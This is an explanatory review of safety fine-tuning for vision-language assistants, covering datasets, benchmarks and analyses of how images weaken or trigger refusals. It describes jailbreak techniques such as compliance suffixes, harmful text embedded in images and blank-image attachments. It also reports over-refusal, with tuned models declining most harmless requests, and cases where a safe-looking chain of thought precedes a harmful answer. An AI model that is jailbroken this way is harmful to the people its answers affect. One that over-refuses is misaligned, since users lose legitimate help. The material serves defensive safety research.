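# Safety fine-tuning data and methods for vision-language assistants

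## How vision-language assistants are built and how their safety is tested

A vision-language assistant is a chat model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. For example, a user can photograph a parking sign and ask whether parking is free on Sundays. Developers usually build such an assistant from an existing language model, often one already trained to refuse harmful requests. The extra training that lets the model use images can weaken those refusals, and the model can also fail to refuse a harmful request that comes through an image. Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to fix both problems, so that the assistant declines harmful requests and still answers harmless ones.

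How well safety fine-tuning works depends partly on which of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) the developers change. The test results also depend on what the testers count as a failure.

### From image to answer

Most assistants have three parts. The vision encoder is a network that turns an image into lists of numbers, called feature vectors. The projector, a much smaller network, maps those vectors into the input space of the language model. The language model, or backbone, produces the answer. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open assistant built from the encoder of an image-text model called CLIP, a single projection matrix and a chat model called Vicuna. Its successor, LLaVA-1.5, is often used in safety experiments.

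Take a photograph of a parcel on a doorstep, with the question "What does the label say?" The encoder cuts the photograph into small squares. At 224 by 224 pixels, with squares 14 pixels wide, that makes 256 of them, and the encoder produces a vector for each. The projector converts every vector to the length that the backbone expects. The backbone's own lookup table does the same for the words of the question. Both sets of vectors then enter the backbone as one sequence, and it predicts the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the path like this:

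V = E(x), Z = P(V), p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

Here x is the image, E the encoder, P the projector, q the question, emb the lookup table, f the backbone, and a the answer. The square brackets mean the question's vectors follow the image's.

Nothing on this path checks for safety. If the assistant refuses, it does so because the backbone assigns a high probability to words such as "I'm sorry", and it must do this from image vectors that its text-only refusal training never included. Lee and colleagues compared the average image vector with the average text vector in one model, GLM-5.2, to which they had attached an encoder without changing the language model's weights. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.02 where the vectors enter the backbone, 0.46 at the twelfth layer and 0.91 at the seventy-seventh.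 In this model, image and text vectors therefore converge only inside the backbone, but an assistant whose parts were trained together may behave differently.

The three-part description is also becoming slightly outdated. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) lists newer designs that depart from it, including Kimi K3, whose encoder is trained from scratch along with the backbone, and models with no encoder, which pass squares of pixels almost directly to the backbone. In the paper's controlled comparisons, models did better on visual questions when some parameters were used only for vision. The paper did not test refusals, and it is an open question how far a safety result from a LLaVA-type assistant applies to a model without an encoder.

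### Which weights each stage of training changes

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the alignment stage, they froze the encoder and the backbone and trained the projection matrix on 595,000 pairs of images and captions. In the second stage, visual instruction tuning, they kept the encoder frozen and trained the projection matrix and the backbone together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. Text-only language models had written those examples from the images' captions and object coordinates.

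Later recipes update more of the model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes training that still begins with a short alignment stage for the projector, but then updates the encoder, projector and backbone together in three further stages, on roughly 2.1 trillion tokens in total. Supervised fine-tuning, distillation (training on the output of stronger models) and reinforcement learning (training on scores for the model's own answers) follow. Lee and colleagues describe updating the encoder and backbone together as the usual practice today, although they trained only a 50-million-parameter projector for a 743-billion-parameter backbone.

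The language-model backbone matters most for safety because its weights hold whatever it learnt about refusing, and visual instruction tuning alters those weights with data chosen mainly to teach it about images. Developers can add safety examples to that data (mixed fine-tuning) or train on them once the assistant is finished (post-hoc fine-tuning). They also differ over which components to update during safety training. *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) updated the projector and the backbone. *SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) kept the projector frozen when fine-tuning models on other groups' safety data for comparison.

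Supervised fine-tuning is the plainest kind of training in all this. The developer supplies a request and a written answer, and training raises the probability of that answer. *ConvCue* (2026), a paper on adding a second image encoder, gives the usual loss for an answer of T tokens:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | image, question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over only the tokens of the answer. The model is given the image and the question and is not trained to predict them. A safety example works the same way, with a refusal as the written answer. The formula therefore rewards reproducing the refusal and has no term for the reason behind it. A model could lower its loss by detecting harm, or by detecting some simpler cue that happens to accompany harm in the training data.

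LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes the update with fewer computing resources. It leaves a weight matrix W fixed, learns two thin matrices B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have a width of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, while full fine-tuning would train about 16.8 million. LLaVA-1.5 is convenient for comparing the two methods because it has both a LoRA version and a fully fine-tuned one.

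### Safe and unsafe images, safe and unsafe text

A text-only request needs one judgement. A request with an image needs three: on the image, on the text, and on the pair.

| Image | Text | Pair | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Safe | A parcel on a doorstep, with "What does the label say?" |
| Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | The same parcel, with "Write a false claim that this never arrived." |
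| Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | An advertisement for a dubious cure for ringing ears, with a request to follow its advice |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | A meme that mocks a religion, with "Write a crueller caption." |
| Safe | Safe | Unsafe | A parcel on a neighbour's doorstep, with "How do I pick this up without anyone noticing?" |

The ear-ringing advertisement comes from VLGuard, a safety dataset of images and instructions that Zong, Bohdal and colleagues built for *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024). The other examples are invented.

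A filter that checks the photograph and the sentence separately will pass both in the example of the neighbour's parcel, because each looks benign alone. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, list inputs that are harmful only together among the new risks of combining media. Rong and colleagues therefore gave each of their 3,000 training pairs separate labels for the image, the text and the combination.

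VLGuard's scheme is coarser. It has safe images with safe instructions, safe images with unsafe instructions, and unsafe images, which the model should refuse whatever the text asks. Refusing every unsafe image seems too blunt for some real uses. For example, a moderator might upload a hateful meme and reasonably ask why people find it offensive, but under this rule the model should refuse. A separate label for the image-text pair at least allows an answer.

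### What the scores measure

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, so a lower rate is safer. An attack may be just one plain sentence. Zong and colleagues use a looser definition that counts any answer without a refusal as a successful attack. Refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines. A high rate is good on harmful requests, but on harmless ones it indicates over-refusal.

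Suppose that testers put 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to three invented models:

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0% | 100 | 100% |
| Refuses selectively | 6 | 6% | 4 | 4% |

A model that refuses every request would get the best possible attack success rate, but it would be useless. Safety fine-tuning can come close to producing such a model. After Rong and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen3-VL model on VLGuard, it refused 98% of the harmless requests in one test set, up from 27%.

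Both rates also depend on how the testers recognise a refusal. A quick method is to search the answer for stock phrases. Rong and colleagues use it during training, with a list that includes "sorry", "cannot" and "unsafe". The method gives the same result every time, but it can miss refusals and also find them where there are none. If an assistant dodges a harmful question by changing the subject and uses none of the phrases, its answer is counted as a successful attack. An assistant that apologises and then complies is counted as refusing. Because "unsafe" is on the list, an assistant that helps with a harmless task and mentions an unsafe step to avoid is also counted as refusing.

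The alternative is to have a second model judge the answer. A judge can take account of meaning, but it can miss harm that lies in the purpose of a text. In an example from Zong and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-13B received a request for a fake review to manipulate a product's sales, and it wrote warm praise of a new smartphone. Phrase matching found no refusal and counted the attack as successful. Llama-Guard, a classifier that labels answers as safe or unsafe, labeled the review safe, presumably because it reads like any other review.

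Phrase matching and Llama-Guard can give very different attack success rates. On the unsafe prompts of XSTest, a text-only test set, Zong and colleagues report a rate of 26.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B by phrase matching and 11.0% by Llama-Guard. Llama-Guard gave the higher rate when they told Vicuna-7B to begin its answers to harmful instructions with an agreeable phrase, at 81% compared with 69% by phrase matching. On the same attack, two of their safety-tuned models both had a rate of 11.15% by phrase matching, but 10.5% and 0.96% by Llama-Guard. Small differences between papers that judge answers differently are therefore weak evidence, though the choice of judge is a much harder way to explain a fall in attack success from most requests to almost none.

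"A model as judge" can also refer to different methods. For the final tests, Rong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade the safety of each answer from 0 to 10 and converted the average to a 100-point scale, so a score of 90 means an average grade of 9, not that 90% of answers were safe. For over-refusal, they used a yes-or-no prompt that tells the judge to treat phrases like "I'm sorry" as signs of a refusal, which reintroduces some of the weakness of phrase matching.

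### The common test sets

AdvBench and XSTest contain no images. AdvBench is a list of harmful instructions, of which Zong and colleagues used 500. Testers often run it a second time with a suffix that tells the model to begin its answer with "Absolutely, here's". XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

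The VLGuard test split has 1,000 images, 558 safe and 442 unsafe. Each safe image comes with one safe and one unsafe instruction, and each unsafe image comes with one instruction.

FigStep turns 500 harmful questions into images of text, so that the harmful wording is no longer in the typed prompt. MM-SafetyBench poses harmful questions in four forms: as text alone, with a computer-generated picture of what the key phrase describes, with an image of the phrase printed in black on white, and with the picture and printed phrase together.

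HarmEval, from Zhang and colleagues, has 265 questions, five for each of 53 categories of harm, and its main score is the share of unsafe answers. SIUO consists of image-text pairs, like the neighbour's parcel, that are risky in combination although the image and text are each safe. Under the judging prompt that Rong and colleagues used for SIUO, a model can also pass without refusing if it alerts the user to the danger. MOSSBench uses harmless requests to test for over-refusal.

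Some of these test sets are closer to the training data than others. Zong and colleagues drew VLGuard's training and test images from the same five collections, and HarmEval is part of the SPA-VL dataset. For a model tuned on VLGuard or SPA-VL, the test from the same project should be easier than an outside test, so a good score on it is weaker evidence of general safety.

### Five approaches and what divides them

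Researchers have tried to make these assistants safer in five main ways. The first is to fine-tune the model on curated image-text datasets such as VLGuard, which pair harmful and harmless requests with suitable answers. The second is preference and reward training, in which the model learns from comparisons between answers or from scores for its own answers. The third is safety training on text alone, in the hope that the model will also refuse harmful requests that include images. The fourth is to try to preserve the safety that the language model had before visual training. The fifth is to leave the assistant unchanged and add a guard classifier, a separate model that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe.

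Supporters of these approaches disagree about whether refusals carry over from text to images, from familiar kinds of harm to new ones, and from one form of answer to another. They also disagree about whether a tuned model recognises harm or reacts to surface cues in the wording and the picture, and about how many refusals of harmless requests the added safety justifies.

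## What visual training does to a language model's refusals

In 2024 Zong and colleagues measured how much visual instruction tuning weakens a language model's refusals. They gave the same prompts to three language models and to the vision-language assistants built on them. The prompts contained no images, so a difference in the assistants' answers suggests that the underlying language model changed.

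### The same prompts before and after visual training

Two of the assistants were LLaVA-1.5 models, built on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna. The third was MiniGPT-v2, built on Meta's Llama-2-Chat. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model answered without a refusal phrase.

| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, with suffix | XSTest, unsafe prompts | XSTest, safe prompts |
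|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.3 | 69.4 | 9.5 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.5 | 78.3 | 26.5 | 91.2 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.4 | 49.8 | 5.5 | 75.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.1 | 74.2 | 10.0 | 85.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 68.4 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.0 | 22.5 | 16.5 | 88.8 |

All three assistants answered more harmful prompts than their backbones did. Llama-2-Chat refused every plain AdvBench instruction, for example, while MiniGPT-v2 answered almost one in five.

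Some of the refusals that visual training removed were over-refusals. The last column shows that the assistants also answered more of the harmless prompts that only sound dangerous. From Vicuna-7B to LLaVA-1.5-7B, the answer rate rose by 17 points on both the unsafe and the safe prompts. On this test, the assistant therefore became more likely to answer in general, and the gap between the two rates stayed about the same.

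When Zong and colleagues scored the answers again with Llama-Guard, some of the gaps disappeared. Vicuna-13B and LLaVA-1.5-13B each gave harmful answers to 1% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, and the two 7B models both had a rate of 81% on AdvBench with the suffix. Other gaps remained. The 7B rate on unsafe XSTest prompts still rose from 1.5% to 11% after visual training, and MiniGPT-v2 gave harmful answers to 12.5% of plain AdvBench instructions, against 2.1% for Llama-2-Chat. Visual training did weaken refusals, but the size of the effect varied widely between models, and phrase matching probably overstated it in places.

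### Harmful examples in the training data

Zong and colleagues then looked for a cause in the data by running Llama-Guard over LLaVA-1.5's training examples. It flagged 247 of them, well under 0.1%. These included explicit sexual material, insults aimed at particular religions, references to drug abuse and prompts written to get round a model's refusals. The true number is probably higher, since Llama-Guard misses some harmful text.

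Retraining without the flagged examples only partly restored the 7B model's refusals. Of the 200 unsafe XSTest prompts, Vicuna-7B answered 19, the original LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 53, and the cleaned version answered 45 (22.5%). Cleaning therefore removed 8 of the 34 answers added by visual training. The 13B model recovered more of its loss, with 11 answers from the backbone, 20 from the original assistant, and 13 from the cleaned version.

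Chance could account for part of the change, because these counts are small and Zong and colleagues report one figure per model. Llama-Guard's scores also show the opposite change on one test, where harmful answers to plain AdvBench instructions rose from 6.9% to 9.4% when the 7B model was trained on the cleaned data.

Cleaning didn't fully restore the backbone's refusals, perhaps because Llama-Guard missed some harmful examples. The harmless examples may also have weakened refusals. Zong and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on even a small amount of text can weaken a language model's safety. A visual instruction dataset consists almost entirely of requests followed by helpful answers, so training on hundreds of thousands of them could plausibly make a model comply more often.

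Models trained with LoRA answered more unsafe prompts than fully fine-tuned ones, even though LoRA trains far fewer parameters. The LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 31% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, compared with 26.5% for the fully fine-tuned version. At 13B, the rates were 14.5% and 10%. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more readily from a small number of examples and so picked up more from the harmful ones.

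If they are right, cleaning the data should close the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. At 7B it did, with rates of 21.5% for LoRA and 22.5% for full fine-tuning. At 13B, the cleaned LoRA model still answered 10.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, compared with 6.5% for the fully fine-tuned model, though the LoRA model did slightly better on AdvBench. The suggestion is plausible, but results from two model sizes are limited evidence for it.

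### Forgotten refusals or untriggered ones

When an assistant complies with a request that its backbone would have refused, visual training may have overwritten the weights that produced refusals, or the refusal behavior may still be there but image inputs fail to trigger it.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to write a false claim that a parcel never arrived. If visual training has removed the language model's ability to refuse, the assistant will comply with the typed request alone, and attaching a photograph of the parcel should make little difference. If the model can still refuse but an image keeps the refusal from being triggered, the assistant will refuse the typed request alone but comply when the photograph is attached. Even a blank image might be enough to make it comply.

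The two explanations also call for different remedies. A forgotten refusal has to be taught again or protected during visual training. Freezing the backbone would rule out forgetting, because the assistant would then process typed prompts exactly as the original language model did. If a refusal is intact but images don't trigger it, making the backbone's image inputs more like its text inputs may be enough. Both problems can occur in one model.

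Zong and colleagues' comparison used no images, so forgetting can explain its results, but refusals that images fail to trigger cannot. For LLaVA, though, forgetting seems too small to be the full explanation. The 7B model answered 6.5% of AdvBench's plain typed instructions and 90.4% of the FigStep questions, which put the harmful wording inside an image. The two test sets contain different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is very large. Other groups found even less forgetting. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies from 2024 in which the tuned backbone was almost as safe as the original.

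### How an image shifts the backbone's activations

Zou and colleagues looked for untriggered refusals in two older assistants, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They collected harmful and harmless requests with images, then made a text-only copy of each by replacing the image with a caption. For each version, they recorded the backbone's activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) at the last input token.

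They first trained a simple linear classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only these activations. On text-only requests, it was right about 90% of the time in the middle layers. A classifier trained and tested on requests with images was right about 65% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for guessing. When they applied the text-trained classifier to requests with images, it labelled about 95% of the harmless requests safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones.

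Zou and colleagues then measured the direction in which images move the activations. At a given layer, they compute

m = mean(harmful requests with images) − mean(the same requests as text)

s = mean(harmless text requests) − mean(harmful text requests)

Here m is the average change from using an image, and s is the direction from "harmful" to "harmless" in the backbone's representation of text. The cosine similarity between m and s measures how much the image makes a harmful request resemble a harmless one. This similarity was higher for groups of requests that got harmful answers than for groups that the model refused.

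That fits the idea that the assistant can still refuse but images fail to trigger the refusal. However, some of the fall in accuracy may come from poor recognition, since a caption can name the weapon or the drug outright, whereas the assistant has to recognise it in a photograph. To separate the effect of having an image from the effect of its content, Zou and colleagues also paired the harmful text requests with a blank image, and they attribute the shift to the visual input itself. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) also points to cases where blank or irrelevant images led assistants to answer requests they would have refused as text. It attributes much of the lost safety to the distance between image and text representations that forms early in visual training.

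Changing the activations directly gives stronger evidence. Zou and colleagues removed the part of the activation shift that lies along the safety direction and kept the rest of the visual information. They report that this made the assistants at least as safe as their backbones, with no further training. That result would have been very unlikely if the backbones had lost their ability to refuse.

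*When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) reports a related test on Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-v1.6 and Phi-3-Vision. The test changed the strength of the refusal direction, which is the direction in a model's activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and is linked to refusing. Weakening it made all three models decline fewer ordinary questions about photographs from the VQA-v2 dataset, and strengthening it made them decline more, with the images unchanged. The test shows that the refusal mechanism still works on image inputs and sometimes makes models refuse when they shouldn't, but it does not measure how well they detect harm.

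### What images do to newer models

LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2 date from 2023, and their failures on typed prompts are a poor guide to today's assistants. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, put 472 harmful requests to ten newer models and varied the image that came with them. The requests stayed fully legible in the typed text. These are the refusal rates of five of the ten, in percent:

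| Model | No image | Blank image | Harmless image | Harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 99.3 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 98.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 77.3 | 67.8 |

Eight of the ten models refused more than 90% of the requests when there was no image, so a user of most of these models is unlikely to get a harmful answer just by typing a harmful request. This doesn't prove that visual training has stopped causing forgetting, because Li and colleagues did not compare the assistants with the language models they came from, and developers may have retrained the assistants to refuse after visual training.

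Images also no longer shift the refusal rate in the same direction for every model. A harmful image cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate by 14 points, and in about half the cases where the model switched to complying, it mentioned the image first. For Qwen3-VL-2B, any of these images raised the refusal rate by at least 10 points.

The models refused less reliably when the harm was only in the image. When Li and colleagues paired harmful images with a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93%. The range was 62% to 100% when the image contained the harmful request as text. This suggests the models refuse more reliably when harm is written out than when it is depicted.

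Li and colleagues found a matching difference inside the backbones when they searched for individual neurons that drive refusals. They tested each neuron by replacing its activation with its average value on safe requests. For harmful text, they found 48 to 130 such neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total, and suppressing them together lowered refusals by 9 to 33 points on requests like those used to find them. For harmful images, they found zero to nine, and suppressing those had no consistent effect. The pattern held both in models with an added vision encoder and in models whose developers describe them as natively multimodal. The older explanation, that text refusals remain intact but images trigger them poorly, therefore still describes part of the problem, but now mainly for harm that appears only in the image.

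Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, isolated the effect of attaching an image by sending each typed request once alone and once with the same blank white picture. On Pixtral-12B, an open model, the picture raised harmful answers from 48% to 81%. It also made LLaVA-1.5-7B 39 points less safe, as the earlier work on activations would predict. But it lowered harmful answers from 18% to 0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made almost no difference on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

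The increase in caution extended to harmless requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of a set of harmless but sensitive requests without the picture and 63% with it. A similar effect can occur without a separate filter run by the company. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B on their own machines with no filter, and attaching the picture raised its refusals of the same harmless requests by 28 to 32 percentage points in three separate runs. Two earlier Qwen generations showed no significant change.

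Neither explanation predicts this extra caution. If images merely failed to trigger refusals, adding a blank picture could lower the refusal rate or leave it unchanged, but not raise it. Safety training with images may have taught some newer models to treat an attachment as a warning sign. Zhang and colleagues observed only the models' answers, so they could not test this.

### Narrow fine-tuning of a finished assistant

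Forgetting remains a risk after release, because companies and researchers often fine-tune assistants for their own tasks. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, tested a deliberately bad case. They built about 1,800 examples that pair photographs of faces with leading questions and racist answers, then trained one model, Gemma3-4B, on 1,500 of them in a single pass. They used LoRA on both the vision and language parts of the model, with ranks from 8 to 256. The rank is the width of LoRA's thin matrices.

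Gulati and Raval then tested the model on subjects unrelated to the training data, using 150 text-only prompts and 250 ordinary questions about photographs. Another model scored each answer from 0 (no problem) to 100 (extreme harm). They kept the worst of three answers to each prompt and averaged those scores. On the questions about photographs, the average rose from 1.4 before training to 70.7 at rank 128. On the text-only prompts, it reached 41.2.

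The effect is large, but the scores aren't refusal rates, because the judge also penalised hostile descriptions and stereotypes. Gulati and Raval told it to choose the higher score when in doubt, and in one case it gave 95 to an invented description of skydiving that had no connection with the image. Keeping only the worst of three answers raises the scores further, although the averages of all three followed the same trend across ranks.

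At rank 8, the model scored 1.2 on the text-only test, no worse than a healthy model, but 39.1 on the test with photographs. Weight changes learnt from images can evidently do damage that appears mostly when there is an image. A model that fails only when given images may therefore still have damaged backbone weights, and a text-only comparison like the earlier one on LLaVA could miss part of the forgetting.

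Gulati and Raval also report that training data needs to be only 10% harmful to cause serious damage. This finding needs checking because they print the same score and margin of error, 39.12 ± 1.51, for the model trained on 10% harmful data and for the rank-8 model trained only on harmful data. Two different experiments are unlikely to match that closely, so one entry may be a mistake. Such a mistake would not affect the rank-128 results.

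Two methods partly repaired the damage. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject lowered the score on photographs from 70.7 to 40.8. Subtracting the average difference between the damaged and original models' activations, which requires no retraining, lowered it to 50.4 at best.

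## The case for curated image-text safety datasets

The most direct way to make an assistant refuse harmful requests involving images is to train it on examples of such requests. Supporters of this approach believe that an assistant needs training data with images to learn about harm in images, and that a few thousand good examples are enough.

Zong and colleagues offered early evidence for both claims. After they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on a text-only safety dataset by Bianchi and colleagues, it still answered 87% of the FigStep questions. The model fine-tuned on VLGuard, their own image-text dataset, answered none. They also varied the number of safety examples from 100 to 2,000. A small number improved refusals of plainly worded harmful requests, while resistance to the "Absolutely, here's" suffix kept growing as they added more.

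### How Zong and colleagues built VLGuard

Zong and colleagues began with 2,000 training images from five existing collections. They took 900 Flickr photographs from Privacy Alert, which labels each photograph by whether it is safe to make public. Another 500 images came from Hateful Memes, 300 from a set showing things like weapons, blood and cigarettes, 200 from a collection of deceptive advertisements, and 100 from a set of harmful political memes.

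They then drew up four categories of harm, with nine subcategories, from OpenAI's and Meta's published usage rules. The numbers of unsafe training images are in brackets.

| Category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Personal data (96) |
| Risky behavior | Professional advice (100), political (109), sexually explicit (199), violence (204) |
| Deception | Disinformation (55) |
| Hateful speech | Sex (82), race (149), other (29) |

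GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, wrote the text. A single prompt instructed it to first classify the image as harmful or harmless. For a harmful image, it chose a category, then wrote a question or instruction about the image and an answer that rejected the request and explained why. For a harmless image, it wrote two requests, one that it could answer and one that OpenAI's usage policy forbade, with an answer to each. For a photograph of a woman watching a musician, for example, it wrote a safe question about what her expression suggests about the encounter and an unsafe one requesting personal details about the people in the picture.

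VLGuard pairs each safe image with both a harmless and a harmful request, so the model must use the text to decide whether to answer or refuse. If safe images came only with harmless requests, the model could learn to judge the image and ignore the text. VLGuard's unsafe images lack this contrast because the response is always a refusal, which the model can predict from the image alone.

Zong and colleagues give the split as 977 harmful and 1,023 safe images, but their breakdown by subcategory reverses the two numbers. The breakdown is probably right, because a later dataset that reused VLGuard's safe images contains 977 safe examples. Either way, the total is about 3,000 pairs of requests and answers.

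### A multi-image dataset that teaches reasoning

In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) accept that models need visual examples to learn about visual harm, but argue that VLGuard's are too simple. Most of its refusals open with "I'm sorry", and most of its unsafe images contain something visibly objectionable. A model can therefore learn to apologize when it sees certain visual features without learning why a request is dangerous. Ding and colleagues call this a safety reasoning gap.

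Ding and colleagues looked for the gap with MSSBench, a test that pairs the same innocent-sounding question with two different photographs. In one situation the model should help, and in the other it should warn the user or decline. After training on VLGuard, InternVL2.5-8B (an open assistant newer than LLaVA-1.5) refused 43% of the questions in the safe situations, and 49% when a blank white image replaced those photographs. Many of the refusals evidently had little to do with the content of the photograph.

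Their remedy is the Multi-Image Safety dataset, or MIS, in which the danger arises from two images and a sentence together. A camera and a bedroom are both ordinary, for instance, but a question about using the first in the second can amount to a request for help with covert filming. Ding and colleagues built the examples in four steps:

1. Language and vision models extracted harmful elements from existing safety test sets.
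2. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model, wrote a harmful question involving two objects, replaced their names with phrases such as "the object in the first image", and softened the remaining wording.
3. An image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, drew the two objects. A vision model compared the pictures with the question and improved the drawing instructions for a second round.
4. Human experts and GPT-4o removed failed examples and sorted the rest. Examples whose text still sounded dangerous became the training set, about 4,000 in all. Those with neutral text became the test set of 2,185.

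The answers in MIS differ from VLGuard's mainly in their order. VLGuard's refusals give reasons and average roughly 50 to 90 words, but the apology comes first, so a model that writes from left to right commits to refusing before it produces any reasoning. For MIS, a larger assistant, InternVL2.5-78B, wrote answers that describe both images, explain the risk the request creates, and only then give a safe response. Ding and colleagues added 500 ordinary questions and trained the backbone and projector in full.

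InternVL2.5-8B's attack success rate fell from 84.5% to 0.2% on the harder part of the MIS test set, where neither image contains anything overtly harmful. The model's average over five tests of general ability rose from 60.5% to 61.3%. Ding and colleagues also trained a version on text alone, using the original questions with the objects named in words. Its attack success rate on the same test was 40.4%. This is good evidence that training against visual harms requires visual examples, because the underlying questions were the same.

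The evidence that the model learnt to reason is weaker. Ding and colleagues ran two useful comparisons. In the first, they gave VLGuard's unsafe examples new answers that began with the reasoning. In the second, they rewrote the MIS answers to begin with "I'm sorry". The table gives InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy on MSSBench in percent, with the average of the two columns added.

| Training data | Safe situations | Unsafe situations | Average |
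|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 3.0 | 51.3 |
| VLGuard | 63.3 | 60.3 | 61.8 |
| VLGuard with reasoned answers | 88.3 | 35.4 | 61.9 |
| MIS | 87.7 | 40.0 | 63.8 |
| MIS with "I'm sorry" first | 43.7 | 72.7 | 58.2 |

A model that always helps, or one that always refuses, would average 50. Reasoned answers made the VLGuard model far more willing to help in safe situations, but it lost as much accuracy in unsafe ones, so its average did not change. MIS scored only two points higher than the original VLGuard. On this test, then, the reasoned answers mostly made the model less cautious and did little to help it tell safe situations from dangerous ones. The scores may slightly understate MIS's performance, since the judge marked some helpful answers in safe situations as wrong for including a warning.

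The results on SIUO are more favourable to MIS. The share of safe answers rose from 24.9% to 71.3% with MIS, compared with 64.2% for VLGuard with reasoned answers. However, SIUO contains only risky combinations, so a model that warned about everything would also score well. On another assistant, MiniCPM-V 2.6, MIS reached only 38.3%, below the 49.7% for VLGuard with reasoned answers.

### Worked deliberation for reasoning models

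Some newer assistants write out a chain of thought before they answer, but VLGuard's refusals contain no such reasoning to learn from. *Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that these reasoning models also need safety fine-tuning. Across three tests of resistance to attacks, their attack success rates were on average about 11.5 points higher than those of the models they were built from. Safety declined less on tests where the danger has to be inferred from the image and text together, and a few models improved. Lou and colleagues therefore tried to use the models' long reasoning to make them safer.

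The researchers took images, questions and answers from VLGuard and from SPA-VL, the preference dataset by Zhang and colleagues, and rewrote SPA-VL answers that were still unsafe. They used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to write out the thinking behind each answer. Because DeepSeek-R1 reads only text, Qwen2.5-VL-72B first described each image in words. DeepSeek-R1 then worked from the description, the question, the existing answer and safety rules for that type of harm.

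The instructions sorted requests into those the model should answer, those it should refuse, and those it should answer with care, such as a question about coping with anxiety. A second language model and human annotators then checked the results. They dropped any example in which the thinking favoured refusal but the answer complied, or the reverse. They also replaced the word "caption" with "image" so that the thinking reads as though it were based on the picture. It was based on a text description, so it lacks any detail the description left out.

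Lou and colleagues report that the dataset has 4,394 examples, but the categories they list add up to 3,417. The difference, 977, equals the number of safe examples. Either the total counts the safe examples twice, or the list omits the unsafe question that VLGuard pairs with each safe image.

They trained two reasoning models with LoRA at rank 8, for one and a half passes through the data. These are the results for R1-Onevision, in percent. The first two columns are attack success rates, and the last is the share of safe answers.

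| Training data | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | SIUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 79.6 | 17.3 |
| VLGuard | 36.6 | 27.2 | 45.5 |
| SPA-VL | 30.0 | 35.3 | 42.5 |
| MIS | 68.0 | 46.0 | 41.9 |
| Think-in-Safety | 15.8 | 21.8 | 71.3 |
| Think-in-Safety, answers only | 20.8 | 16.4 | 63.5 |

Think-in-Safety did better than the three older datasets on every measure here, but the written deliberation explains only part of this. With the thinking removed (last row), the model kept most of the improvement and did better on MM-SafetyBench than it had with the thinking. Much of the benefit must come from the choice of examples and the rewritten answers. The thinking mattered more for the second model, LLaVA-CoT, whose attack success rate on FigStep was 12.2% with it and 28.6% without it.

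Safe thinking also doesn't guarantee a safe answer. Lou and colleagues judged the thinking and the answers separately on FigStep. Almost all of R1-Onevision's remaining failures (15.6 of the 15.8 points) followed thinking that the judge had rated safe, so a company that checked only the chain of thought would miss them.

### Unrelated images and noise

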